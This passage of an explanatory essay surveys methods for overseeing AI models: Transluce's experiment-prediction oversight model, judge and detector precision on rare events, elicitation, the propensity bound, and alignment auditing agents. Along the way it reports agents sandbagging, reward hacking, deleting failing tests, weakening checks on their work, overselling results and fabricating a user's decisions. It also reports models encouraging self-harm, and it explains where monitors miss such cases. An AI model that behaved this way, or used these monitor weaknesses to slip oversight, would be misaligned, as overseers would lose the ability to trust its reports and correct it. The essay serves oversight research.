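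The observer's lead also depended on the test conditions. The scores in the table come from immediate answers. When the methods reasoned before stating a probability, the observer averaged 0.823, about the same as GLM-5.3, a general-purpose model that read only the transcript. The assistant's replies contained no written reasoning, so transcript readers had less evidence than they might otherwise have had. The test of cheating on programming tasks used only 40 examples.

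An observer inside the subject model would also lack two of the advantages that Steinhardt claimed for specialised helpers. It can't be smaller than its subject, and training it requires access to the subject's weights, so independent groups would need the developer's permission to build one for a closed commercial model. Activation oracles don't entirely avoid these problems, since they are usually modified copies of the subject.

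### A model trained on the results of experiments

In July 2026, Transluce published a plan by Steinhardt to train one oversight model for all the questions in the grid. Steinhardt sought a training task that could do for oversight what predicting the next token did for language. The plan proposes training the model to predict the results of experiments on a subject model, with each experiment written as a short Python program.

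The programs can intervene on the subject model, for example by changing its prompt, altering its activations or training it further, and then measure the effect by sampling replies or reading activations. Each program prints the quantities an overseer cares about. Running it gives the correct answer, so no person has to label anything.

One such program is the sandbagging check described earlier, which tests whether announcing a safety evaluation lowers the subject model's average rating by more than 1.5 points. The program takes a description of a type of task, such as "moderate-difficulty coding tasks", and a general-purpose assistant (Claude Opus 4.8 in the plan's example) writes 20 tasks that fit it.

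An overseer wants to run this in reverse, starting from a drop in quality and finding the types of task that cause it. The program makes this possible by printing its result first and the description second. During training, the oversight model reads the code, sees that the drop exceeded 1.5 points and has to predict the description that comes next. To predict well, it must learn which types of task tend to produce a drop. This is Bayesian inference, or reasoning from an effect to its probable causes:

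P(description | drop) = P(drop | description) × P(description) / P(drop)

Suppose the training data includes 10,000 descriptions, and 500 of them are about computer security. If 40% of the security descriptions lead to a drop, there are 200 such cases. If only 2% of the other 9,500 do, there are another 190. Given a drop, a well-trained model should then predict a security description about 51% of the time, although only 5% of all the descriptions are about security. Overseers could sample the model's predictions and run the program on each to check whether it leads to a drop.

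The answer depends on the mix of descriptions in the training data. If half of them were about security and the same percentages applied, the model should predict a security description about 95% of the time. Transluce acknowledges that an unnatural mix could lead to poor inferences. Adapting text from real sources is one way to get realistic inputs, but the plan lists this as an unsolved problem.

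Chance will also produce some drops. Suppose the announcement has no effect on the subject model, and ratings of repeated answers to the same task have a standard deviation of two points. The average difference over 20 tasks then has a standard deviation of about 0.63, and about 90 in 10,000 descriptions would pass the threshold by luck. Running the program again on new tasks would eliminate nearly all of these lucky passes, which is an advantage of findings that anyone can test.

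A second run would not help if the program measured the wrong thing. For example, a model that sees an announcement of a safety evaluation may become more cautious and refuse part of a task. The judge model would then give it a lower rating, and the program would count this as sandbagging. Transluce argues that its training data can never be wrong, because each result comes from running the code. That is true of the results, but it doesn't guarantee that the program measures what the overseer asked about. The plan's central hypothesis covers only questions that can be well defined, and defining them is often the hard part.

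### Scale, stages and results so far

Transluce aims for about 100,000 programs. It estimates that at least 10,000 research papers on how AI models work are suitable, with around ten experiments in each. It wants an AI assistant to turn these experiments into code. The code does not have to match the paper exactly, because the oversight model learns from what the code does when it runs. In one trial, Claude turned a description from a paper on steering Llama 2 into a program that compares a model's activations for sycophantic and honest answers.

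Each program would run on about 10,000 inputs, giving a billion records and about a trillion tokens. That is comparable to the amount of text used to pretrain models with tens of billions of weights. Producing the records could take a lot of compute. One run of the sandbagging check needs 40 replies from the subject model and 40 ratings, so a billion runs of that size would need 40 billion of each. Many experiments would need much less compute, but some would involve training the subject model again.

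After this stage, the oversight model should make plausible guesses, but it would seldom find the exact prompt that triggers a rare behaviour. Reinforcement learning would then train it to reason, try several answers and improve them, with a reward based partly on a measure called the propensity bound. Finally, it would learn to turn ordinary questions into programs, and people would rate whether the programs captured what they had asked. A user would receive the program, an explanation, some proposed inputs and the results, and could rerun the program to check.

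The plan has five stages, each with results that would justify moving on to the next.

| Stage | Training | Main sign of success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Separate tasks, about 10,000 records each; up to about 8 billion weights | Predictions improve steadily, and the model succeeds more often on easy tasks |
| 2 | About 100 tasks together, 100,000 records in all; 8–30 billion weights | Learning many tasks improves performance on individual ones |
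| 3 | 1–10 million records; 30–100 billion weights | With no extra training for a task, the model beats several baselines and later the stage 1 models |
| 4 | Reinforcement learning on provoking behaviours | The model at least comes close to an evolutionary search with the same computing budget |
| 5 | Reinforcement learning on many kinds of task | Training on all of them together beats training on any one alone |

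Stages 2 and 5 matter most for the idea of a single oversight model. If learning to predict activations doesn't help a model find dangerous prompts, for example, a collection of narrow helpers would work just as well.

By early December 2026, the results covered only parts of this plan. In *Oversight Foundation Models*, a talk on September 1, Steinhardt (2026) reported training helpers with up to 1.1 trillion weights, over ten times the largest size in the first three stages. Some of these helpers may be so large because an activation oracle built from a copy of its subject has to be at least as big as the subject. The talk also reported measurements of how performance on hard tasks, such as provoking behaviours, changes with scale.

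Transluce's list of publications, *Research*, includes three reports on scaling released since the plan appeared. One from August covers getting models to produce an exact piece of text, another from August covers enlarging activation oracles, and one from November covers predicting the effects of further training. Each addresses a single kind of task, so they fit stage 1 better than stage 2. None of their titles mentions learning across tasks.

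Even success at every stage might not show that overseers need a specialised model. The stages compare the oversight model with earlier versions of itself, with evolutionary search and with "several reasonable baselines", which the plan does not name. No stage explicitly requires the model to beat a current general-purpose assistant with the same tools and computing budget.

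## Finding rare events in records of model behaviour

A good summary keeps what is typical of a record, so it tends to leave out rare events, which are part of Steinhardt's case for specialised helpers. If the overnight repair agent fixes 40 bugs and deletes one failing test, a 100-word summary will describe the repairs. If it deletes 20 tests over 10,000 nights, a summary of all those nights will cover the three or four most common patterns and omit the deletions.

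Evaluators usually report the share of attempts that succeeded, which doesn't show why the others failed. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers 6,390 attempts at hacking exercises by agents built on nine models. The transcripts, many as long as a novel, showed that one agent had refused the task in 10% of its attempts and that another had triggered its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. Neither kind of failure is evidence of low ability. Both were common enough to turn up in a modest sample, but an event that happens once in 10,000 runs is not.

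### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose a company has a million transcripts, of which 100 contain something bad. Its detector has 90% recall and wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts. It finds 90 bad transcripts but also flags 9,999 harmless ones, so its precision is 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%. At ten minutes per flag, a reviewer would need about 1,700 hours to check them all and would find a real case roughly every 19 hours. For half of the flags to be right at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 harmless transcripts.

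*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured how often detectors' alerts are right when attacks are rare. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, but with the threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, only 7.6% of its alerts were right when 2% of runs were attacks, and 0.4% when 0.1% were. At the 2% attack rate, its precision was 11.7% when the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% when they were easy to mistake for attacks, so a benchmark full of easy harmless examples will overstate a detector's precision.

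A second check that uses more computation can remove most of the false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives figures for a system that blocks dangerous actions by a programming agent. A general-purpose model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, first gives a one-token verdict on each risky action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the verdict is to block, the model reconsiders the action, this time reasoning before it answers. The first step alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. The two steps together blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones.

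The reasoning step therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms and lost about 11% of the real catches. If a second check did the same for the company's 10,089 flags, about 80 real cases and 470 false alarms would remain. Precision would rise from 0.9% to about 15%, and the reading time would fall to about 92 hours. These estimates are rough, because Anthropic's figures are for single actions and its set of real dangerous actions had 52 examples. A second check also can't recover the ten cases that the detector missed, because it would run only on flagged cases.

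Using a cheap model to flag transcripts and running a strong model only on those flagged saves money. Suppose there are one million transcripts of 50,000 tokens each, and the cheap model flags about 1% of them. The cheap model costs $0.10 per million tokens and the strong one $5. Running the strong model on every transcript would cost $250,000. Running the cheap model on every transcript and the strong one on the flagged transcripts would cost about $7,500.

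### Keywords and judge models

Searching transcripts by keyword takes little compute and works well for fixed wording, such as the error message "command not found". *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by researchers at AISI, its US counterpart CAISI, the evaluator METR and other organisations, describes a case where it worked less well. Models had done unexpectedly badly on a set of cybersecurity challenges, and the researchers suspected that some were refusing to try. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others, because models refused in many ways.

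Keyword search can still help find the first examples of a behaviour. For *MALT*, a METR dataset for testing detectors, Parikh and Wijk (2025) combined it with human labelling and a check for odd scores. They found 103 cases in which agents tried to get around the rules of a task without being prompted to.

Dubois and colleagues next had a judge model label every transcript as no refusal, partial, indirect or critical. The judge read each transcript in full, because a model may refuse at first and comply later. The guide tries to prevent several kinds of judge error. Some judges start doing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, so the prompt has to mark clearly where the transcript begins and ends. Some report things that aren't there, so the judge should cite the relevant passage. Judges also struggle with long texts. Splitting a transcript helps, but it can hide a contradiction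 between a plan near the start and an action 200 pages later.

On 400 labelled transcripts, the judge distinguished refusals from other runs almost perfectly and chose the correct one of the four labels 99% of the time. But while reviewing these results, the researchers noticed that some models gave up and claimed that the challenge was unsolvable, so they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this. A high score shows that a judge applies a definition the way the labeller does, but the definition may be incomplete.

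Refusals were fairly common in these transcripts, and checking a judge is much harder when the behaviour is rare. The guide recommends that people label a sample of transcripts from every verdict category, including those the judge did not flag, ideally without seeing the verdicts. In the million-transcript example, the ten missed cases are among nearly 990,000 unflagged transcripts. A random sample of 1,000 of those transcripts has about a 1% chance of including any of the missed cases.

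Dubois and colleagues therefore suggest searching more broadly before labelling. An evaluator looking for agents that cheated by finding answers online could first flag every use of the internet, then check those transcripts by hand. Another option is to add synthetic examples. Neither fully solves the problem, since the broad search may miss cases and synthetic examples may be easier to spot than real ones. The guide lists as open questions how large a validation sample should be and how quickly judges become less reliable as transcripts get longer.

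### Layered summaries and clusters

Someone reading transcripts one at a time can miss harm that appears only across many of them. For example, a request for Claude to click a button on a website could be software testing or part of a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic dealt with this problem after it enabled Claude to operate a computer.

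A model first summarises each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, in a few hundred tokens. The summary records what the user wanted and what happened in the real world. Hundreds of summaries, usually all from one user, then fit into a single prompt, and the model writes a report on the overall pattern of use. In the report, the model assigns a level of harm, which determines what people review, and cites particular interactions so that reviewers can check its claims.

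This summariser, unlike an ordinary one, has instructions about what its readers are looking for. The prompt describes known harms and asks the model to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. For example, the model flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although the list of harms did not cover them.

Anthropic's reviewers compared a sample of the individual summaries with the original interactions. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether an interaction was harmful. These rates may still be too low for finding rare events. If one interaction in 10,000 is seriously harmful, incomplete summaries are 200 times as common as harmful interactions, so the summaries could fail on the harmful interactions and still score well on average. Sumers and colleagues call the reports on users highly reliable but give no precision or recall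 for them.

Clustering groups similar records so that people can see broad patterns without reading everything. Anthropic's Clio system summarises conversations from many users and clusters them. But a single odd event has no similar records to be grouped with, so clustering is more useful for rare events after a judge has picked out the suspicious transcripts.

Docent supports this order. In the example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, a model reads each transcript separately and reports whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and why. A model then receives all the answers in a single prompt and groups them by cause. For 100 transcripts, this takes 101 model calls.

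### Turning a worry into a rubric

Transluce warns that a judge model applies the wording of its rubric literally, but overseers often start with only a vague worry. Docent's rubric tool was designed to help them turn that worry into a precise rubric. The user types a rough description, and an AI agent reads a sample of the transcripts, proposes a rubric and asks about borderline cases. The user can also mark verdicts that seem wrong, and the agent rewrites the rubric accordingly. For sensitive areas, Schwettmann suggests showing the result to human experts.

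Transluce no longer recommends this tool as the main way to use Docent. A coding agent now writes the whole analysis as a program, which the user can review and change. People still have to look at examples to decide what counts as the behaviour they are looking for, as Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (2026) shows. The researchers studied 8,600 real sessions with programming agents, some from a public dataset and some from their own work. They looked for overselling, in which an agent makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it is, and monitor evasion, in which it weakens a check on its work without permission.

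Claude Fable drafted a rubric for each behaviour from an informal description and some annotated transcripts, and the researchers edited it. Claude Opus 5 then judged 100 random sessions, and the researchers revised the rubrics after checking the cases it had called severe. Later, GPT-5.6 Sol argued as strongly as it could against each severe verdict before deciding whether the verdict should stand. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and revised the rubrics again.

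The rubrics' worked examples show how fine the distinctions are. One agent listed a new menu link under "Verified working", although the link was on a page behind a login the agent could not get past. Under the rubric, this is overselling but not severe. In a severe case, a broken tool returned 16 empty replies to questions meant for the user, and the agent made up an answer to each and saved the answers as the user's decisions.

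In the public sessions, the judge found overselling in 34.7% and severe overselling in 1.8%. For monitor evasion, the figures were 14.7% and 1.9%. The rubric's severity threshold can therefore change the count by a factor of 19 for overselling and 8 for evasion, far more than a modest improvement in the judge would. The rates also depend on which users are in the dataset. Almost half of the severe evasion cases came from one user, possibly because that user's instructions included many explicit rules about code review.

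Every model in this study was general-purpose, although Transluce argues for specialised helpers. The study does not report the judge's precision or recall, and its extra checks mainly targeted false alarms among severe cases, so the judge may have missed some cases. The researchers also found lies by omission hard to catch. If an agent says code is ready to merge but never ran a required review, the judge has to check the whole transcript to confirm the review didn't happen.

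### Looking for failures that nobody has named

Someone also has to think of a behaviour before they can write a rubric for it. OpenAI tried to get around this by using the reactions of ChatGPT's users. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how judge models searched past conversations, from users whose settings allowed it, for signs that the user's mood was getting worse. The judges then assessed whether ChatGPT had done something wrong that might explain the change, and models grouped the problems by theme.

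Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were about twice as likely to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. In one, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete certain data, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. It did not ask what the user meant or suggest a backup. In another, ChatGPT promised to work in the background, which it could not do, and the user waited for hours. The judges also noticed an assistant ending eight messages in a row with the same offer of further help, which was harmless each time but annoyed the user when repeated.

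A signal that doubles the odds of a violation narrows the search only a little. Suppose 10% of conversations show a worsening mood, and violations occur in 2 in 1,000 of those and 1 in 1,000 of the rest. Searching only that 10% would find at most 18% of all violations, and 998 of every 1,000 conversations searched would contain none, so nearly all of the precision has to come from the judge's diagnosis. The method is also likely to miss harm that users enjoy, such as flattery.

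OpenAI tested three general-purpose reasoning models as judges on a mixture of real conversations and attempts by testers to provoke bad behaviour. GPT-5 did better than o3, and o3 did better than o1, on two measures. One was calibration, or how closely the judge's severity ratings, from 0 to 7, matched those of human experts. The other was the F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

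F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. In the million-transcript example, the detector has 90% recall but an F1 score of 0.018, because its precision is low. The second check would raise this to about 0.25. But F1 depends heavily on how common the bad cases are. If half of the transcripts were bad, the original detector's precision would be 99% and its F1 score 0.94. OpenAI deliberately used a test set with a higher proportion of problem cases than real traffic, so its results are better evidence of which judge is best than of how many false alarms each would raise in practice.

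The ranking suggests that this kind of detection depends mainly on general ability. The judges came from successive generations of general-purpose models, and the newest found more of the real problems without a matching rise in false alarms. Letting a judge think for longer also improved calibration, but by less than using a newer model did. Sheahan concludes that o1, about a year old at the time, was not good enough for the job. But the generations differed in more than general ability, and OpenAI did not test a model trained specially to find such problems.

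### Trained detectors against prompted models

Few experiments directly compare trained detectors with prompted general-purpose models on rare misbehaviour, and even fewer report recall at a fixed false-alarm rate or compare costs. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) comes close to such a comparison. It tested detectors on sessions in which an attacker had tampered with an agent's tools. With the false-alarm rate limited to 5%, three trained detectors caught 92% to 99% of the malicious sessions. One was a fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model.

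A prompted Qwen model caught 73% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 7.3%. When false alarms were limited to 5%, it caught only 0.7%, because it had given many sessions the same confidence score. A threshold has to include all tied sessions or none, and including them would have exceeded the limit. This drop reflects coarse scoring more than poor judgement, and averaging several answers might partly fix it. But even at its own threshold, Qwen caught fewer attacks and raised more false alarms than the trained detectors, whose false-alarm rates were between 2.6% and 4.0%.

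Training can also save money by making a small model as good as a large one. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested models trained to label text according to written policies. An answer counted as correct only if the model applied every policy in the prompt correctly. The smaller trained model scored 43.6%, compared with 32.1% for the same model without this training and 43.2% for GPT-5 with reasoning. On a public test of toxic messages, GPT-5 scored slightly higher. The tests did not involve rare events, and OpenAI has since released stronger general models. OpenAI also notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform the safeguard models. It uses small classifiers to choose what a larger model should read.

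*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested how well six inexpensive general-purpose models detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the intended task. On 5,021 examples, the best had an AUROC of 0.962. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which was almost as good, wrongly flagged 2.2% of clean examples. At that rate, a million clean transcripts would produce about 22,000 false alarms. On two datasets of agents using tools over many steps, the four strongest models with full results had recall 25 to 28 percentage points lower than on the other sources. When the researchers fine-tuned a detector on all but one source at a time, detection improved on the omitted source in five of six cases, so the training usually carried over to new data.

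An agent that fails honestly can look much like one that cheats. Kezendirane (2026), in *Hacking or Just Failing?*, gave agents a set of orders to check against delivery records. The agents' visible score was the share of listed orders they had marked complete. They could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without evidence. Of 60 runs by a small Llama agent, 14 contained an attempt to cheat and 35 were honest failures.

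A simple program that checked for those two tricks caught all 14 attempts and wrongly flagged one honest failure. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, given a prompt that defined cheating by its effect on the score, caught only nine attempts and also flagged one honest failure. The specialised detector that cost least to run worked best when the trick was known and clearly defined.

A third trick, which neither the program nor the prompt mentioned, was to add irrelevant orders to the list and complete them. An agent that has finished two of four orders can raise its score from 50% to 67% by adding and completing two more. In 5 scripted runs and then 25 more, Gemini usually described this accurately but never called it cheating. The smaller Llama monitor flagged all 25 of the later runs when it saw the full record, but its explanations described things that had not happened. This was one artificial task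 with small models, and a stronger judge might have recognised the trick as cheating.

Trained detectors have trouble with unfamiliar failures too. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) trained safety classifiers on ordinary harmful conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of failure that the training data left out, including extreme flattery and lying about tool use. With false alarms limited to about 1% of ordinary safe conversations, the classifiers caught only 39% of the failures on average. Adding detectors that flag anything unlike the training data raised this to 45%, a bigger gain than making the classifier 20 times larger. But unusual conversations are often harmless, so these detectors can raise more false alarms in real use. Because the test required failures that were new to the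 classifiers, the researchers could not include a comparison with off-the-shelf assistants that may already have learned about them.

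## Provoking rare behaviour before users meet it

A detector can find only behaviour that is already in the records, and an unused model has no records. To learn about its rare behaviour before release, developers have to provoke it themselves. The obvious way is to send the model many ordinary prompts and have a judge model check the replies.

### What random testing misses

If a behaviour appears in a share p of all replies, the chance that n independent replies contain no case of it is (1 − p)^n. For a behaviour that appears once in 1,000 replies, a tester who collects 1,000 replies will miss it 37% of the time, and one who collects 3,000 will miss it 5% of the time. In general, a tester who finds nothing in n replies can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3/n.

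An assistant that writes 100 million replies a day would show a one-in-a-million behaviour about 100 times daily. A tester would need three million replies for a 95% chance of seeing it once, and about 100 million to measure its rate with a relative standard error of 10%. To avoid generating so many replies, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the probability that each test query produces the behaviour, then extrapolate from the largest of these probabilities to forecast the risk over far more queries than they tested. But *BLOOM-WILT*, a paper on automated testing, argues that an example of the behaviour is more useful than a probability, because developers can inspect it to find the cause and reuse it in training.

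A behaviour that is rare overall can also be common on particular prompts. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 triggers the behaviour half the time and the others never do. The overall rate is 1 in 20,000, but anyone who has a triggering prompt will probably see the behaviour within a few tries. Researchers call the search for such prompts elicitation.

A successful search also lets testers measure the rate with fewer prompts. Suppose a tester has learned what kind of prompt triggers the behaviour, uses that kind for half of a 100-prompt test, and sees the behaviour in about 25 replies. Triggering prompts are 5,000 times as common in the test as in ordinary use, so the tester divides 25% by 5,000 to get a rate of 1 in 20,000. This method is called importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Language Model Outputs* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) presents it as an alternative to counting cases in a random sample.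 *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) found that it beat both random sampling and a method that extrapolates from the model's internal scores, though only on small models. The correction depends on how common triggering prompts are in ordinary use, which testers often don't know.

Testers can also alter the subject model so that its rare behaviour becomes common. The interpretability company Goodfire compares the scores a model gives each possible next token before and after its later training, and exaggerates the difference. If that training made an unwanted reply slightly more likely, the altered model should give it much more often. The rate in the altered model is a poor estimate of the rate in the real one, but testers can learn from the examples what to look for.

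### Helpers trained to work backwards

Elicitation means finding a prompt that makes a model give a particular reply. This is harder than running the model on a prompt and reading its reply, but those ordinary runs can supply training data for the harder task. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 3.1 8B on a million snippets of web text, recorded how it continued each one, and trained a helper model of the same size to predict the snippet from the continuation.

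This helper wrote prompts on the right topic, but they often failed to elicit the exact reply wanted. The researchers therefore had it write several prompts for each desired reply and calculated how probable the subject model was to give that reply after each one. They then trained the helper with DPO, using the prompt in each pair that made the reply more probable as the preferred output. The subject model's probabilities determined the ranking, so no person or judge model had to compare the prompts.

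The helper soon settled on telling the subject model to repeat the desired text, which worked but revealed little. In later rounds, the researchers lowered the reward for any prompt that earlier versions of the helper were likely to write, which led to other strategies, such as starting a passage that the desired reply would naturally continue.

For behaviour described by a rubric, Li and colleagues used two helpers. One writes a reply that would satisfy the rubric, and the other searches for a prompt that makes the subject model likely to give that reply. Training a single helper directly on the judge model's score worked significantly worse.

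They tested this on 3,600 common misconceptions, such as the belief that red makes bulls angry. One prompt asked which sights and sounds matadors use to provoke a bull, and the model replied that the cape's colour stimulates the animal's instinct to charge. The full method got the subject model to support 85% of the misconceptions, using 25 prompts for each. It also got the model to show 81% of 3,804 disturbed behaviours taken from a psychiatric manual, such as describing intrusive thoughts and repetitive actions to suppress them.

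Most of this success came from the first stage of training. A helper that had only learned to predict prompts from replies already reached 82% on misconceptions and 76% on disturbed behaviours. The subject was also a small model that had probably learned many of the misconceptions, so repeating them was not especially rare behaviour. And because Llama 3.1 8B was both subject and judge, some of the successes may be judging errors.

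Chowdhury and other researchers at Transluce later trained helpers with reinforcement learning to find rarer behaviour. According to *3b1b Talent*, a page where the mathematics video channel 3Blue1Brown profiles employers, the helpers wrote realistic prompts for Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models and found behaviour that nobody had reported, including models encouraging self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming messages.

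The main difficulty was the reward. If a prompt produces the behaviour once in 10,000 replies, checking a few dozen replies with a judge model will almost always give a score of zero. A useless prompt also scores zero, so reinforcement learning has no signal for favouring the better one. Schwettmann said Transluce solved this by taking replies from a separate proposal model, which gives a smoother reward called the propensity bound.

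### The propensity bound

The proposal model deliberately writes replies that show the behaviour. Instead of waiting for the subject model to write one, the researchers can then calculate how probable it was to do so. For a prompt x, let p(y|x) be the probability that the subject model gives reply y, and q(y|x) the probability that the proposal model does. The judge's verdict is 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't, and λ sets how much a positive verdict is worth. Transluce defines the bound as:

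bound = average, over replies y from q, of [log p(y|x) − log q(y|x) + λ × Judge(x, y)]

What it bounds is s, the share of the subject model's own replies to x that show the behaviour. To derive this, take the average of e^(λ × Judge) over the subject model's own replies. A reply that shows the behaviour contributes e^λ and any other reply contributes 1, so the average is:

s × e^λ + (1 − s) = 1 + (e^λ − 1)s

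The proposal model's replies give the same average if each one has the weight p(y|x)/q(y|x), which corrects for how much more often the proposal model writes it. This is importance sampling again, applied to replies instead of prompts. The logarithm of each weighted term is exactly the expression in square brackets in the definition. The average of several logarithms is never higher than the logarithm of the average, a rule called Jensen's inequality. Therefore:

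bound ≤ log[1 + (e^λ − 1)s]

Solving for s gives the smallest rate that is consistent with a given bound:

s ≥ (e^bound − 1)/(e^λ − 1)

Suppose λ is 10 and every reply from the proposal model shows the behaviour, so the judge's part of the bound is always 10. If log p − log q averages −9 for one prompt, the bound is 1, and the subject model must show the behaviour at a rate of at least about 1 in 12,800 replies. If it averages −8 for a second prompt, the bound is 2, and the rate is at least 1 in 3,450.

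If the true rates equalled these minimums, a test of 100 replies to each prompt would most likely miss the behaviour both times. But the bound is a full point higher for the second prompt, so training can move towards that prompt long before the subject model shows the behaviour in a test. The same training improves the proposal model, because the bound rises when that model's replies become more like what the subject model would write, as long as they still show the behaviour.

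The same inequality applies to a set of prompts, with s as the average rate across them. Transluce's newer version of the reward, designed for its planned oversight foundation model, also favours natural prompts by adding their probability under an ordinary language model. Transluce gives the example of a hypothetical search for prompts that make a model switch languages without being asked. Requesting an answer in two languages fails because the switch is no longer spontaneous. Asking what a grandmother's Spanish saying means works better, because both the question and some Spanish in the reply are natural.

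A high bound proves that the behaviour occurs, but a low one may just mean that the proposal model is poor at imitating the subject model. The calculation also needs the subject model's probabilities, so it can't be used on commercial models that return only text. Because s is the rate at which the judge model reports the behaviour, a bound computed with a faulty rubric would hold for that rate but might not hold for the behaviour's actual rate.

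### A catalogue of odd behaviour

Faulty rubrics mattered in Transluce's largest search so far. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, July 2026) contains more than 175,000 transcripts from six open-weight models, grouped into over 1,300 patterns of prompts. Each behaviour appears in response to a single user message. Some are fairly harmless, such as making up the user's name or answering an English question in Russian. Others include unwanted sexual advances, encouragement of self-harm and, in one case, encouragement of suicide.

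The researchers searched for prompts in two ways. One method had access to the subject model's internals and repeatedly changed prompts, keeping those that came closest to producing a given behaviour. The other generated and tested prompts in bulk. Neither needs a specially trained searcher, so the catalogue shows the value of searching at scale more than that of training a helper to search.

A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, checked each reply against a rubric of yes-or-no questions. The search often exploited gaps in these rubrics, especially when the behaviour was hard to produce. An early rubric for self-harm, for example, counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. This is the same over-optimisation seen earlier with summaries, except that here the search was optimising prompts. To repair a rubric, a person labelled transcripts the search had found, and a language model revised the rubric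 wherever the judge and the person disagreed. This process continued until the judge consistently agreed with the person.

After grouping similar prompts, the researchers sampled many new replies to estimate how often each behaviour occurs. The new samples are essential because a search keeps prompts that produced the behaviour, even if they did so by luck. If 10,000 prompts each have a 1% chance of producing a behaviour and a tester tries each one once, about 100 will succeed. Those 100 prompts would seem to work every time based on that one try, but new replies would show the true rate of 1%. In WeirdChat, the rates ranged from about 1% of replies to nearly all of them.

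These rates apply to particular prompts, not to ordinary use. A behaviour that appears in half of the replies to one kind of prompt is a serious problem if thousands of people send such prompts every day, but not if nobody does. Schwettmann acknowledged this limitation in 2025 and suggested measuring behaviour in real user data or building realistic simulations of users. The catalogue also can't show what the searches missed. Chowdhury and colleagues do not yet know why the models behave this way, but the catalogue gives other researchers a large set of reproducible examples to explain.

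### General-purpose models as auditors

A general-purpose model can also search for hidden behaviour if it has instructions and tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three agents that do this. The researchers tested the agents on models they had trained or instructed to misbehave in known ways, so they could check the agents' findings.

| Agent | Task | Result | Main weakness |
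|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator | Find a model's hidden goal | 13% of investigations solved, 42% with many runs pooled | Fixed on early hypotheses |
| Evaluation builder | Write a test for a named behaviour | 88% of tests told altered models from normal ones | Failed on a few subtle or rare behaviours |
| Red-teaming agent | Find unspecified problems through hundreds of conversations | 7 of 10 planted behaviours found | Left many transcripts for people to review |

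The investigator could chat with the subject model, search its training data and use tools to inspect its internals. In one investigation, those tools suggested that the model recommended bottled water too often. When the investigator asked for advice on a trip to Switzerland, the model told it to pack bottled water. Pooling helped because separate runs began with different guesses. Four independent runs, each with a 13% chance of success, would include at least one success 43% of the time, so the pooled result is about what four tries would achieve with a perfect way of choosing between them.

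The 13% and 42% may be optimistic, because Anthropic used the same hidden-goal test to develop the investigator. Planted behaviours may also differ from those that arise by accident. For rare behaviour, the evaluation builder's failures matter more than its 88% average, because it failed mostly on the subtle and rare cases that ordinary testing also misses.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested a newer investigator, the small general-purpose model Claude Haiku 4.5, on 56 models. Each of the 56 had one of 14 hidden behaviours and was trained not to admit it. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools. It could submit up to ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any guess was right.

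With ordinary conversation alone, the investigator succeeded about 37% of the time. It easily found flattery, which appeared in nearly every reply, but often missed behaviour that depended on context. One model, for instance, gave only enthusiastic feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. The best tools raised success above 50%. They had another model write a varied set of prompts, ran them on the subject model and returned the results. One of these tools had the subject model write messages as if it were the user. Some introduced the user as an Anthropic researcher, and sending those back to the model triggered the hidden behaviour.

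The investigator often used a good tool only five or ten times before going back to ordinary conversation. Making it search more systematically helped without any new training, so part of the shortfall came from how it searched.

Anthropic has also released tools for testing models that have no planted behaviour. *Petri*, released in October 2025, uses one model as an auditor and another as a judge. The auditor receives a short description of a scenario and plays the user. According to Anthropic, it can also invent tools for the model being tested, make up their results, and rewind the conversation to try something else. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a companion tool, takes one behaviour, generates many scenarios around it and reports how often it appears.

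Bloom distinguished nine of ten deliberately altered models from their normal versions. The exception was self-promotion, which the normal model showed just as often. Bloom's results depend on which model searches for the behaviour. One trait planted in a model was becoming peppier as a conversation goes on. Most searchers found a gap of about six points on a ten-point scale between the altered and normal models, but GPT-5 found a gap of one point. A low rate can therefore mean that the behaviour is rare or that the searcher is poor at provoking it.

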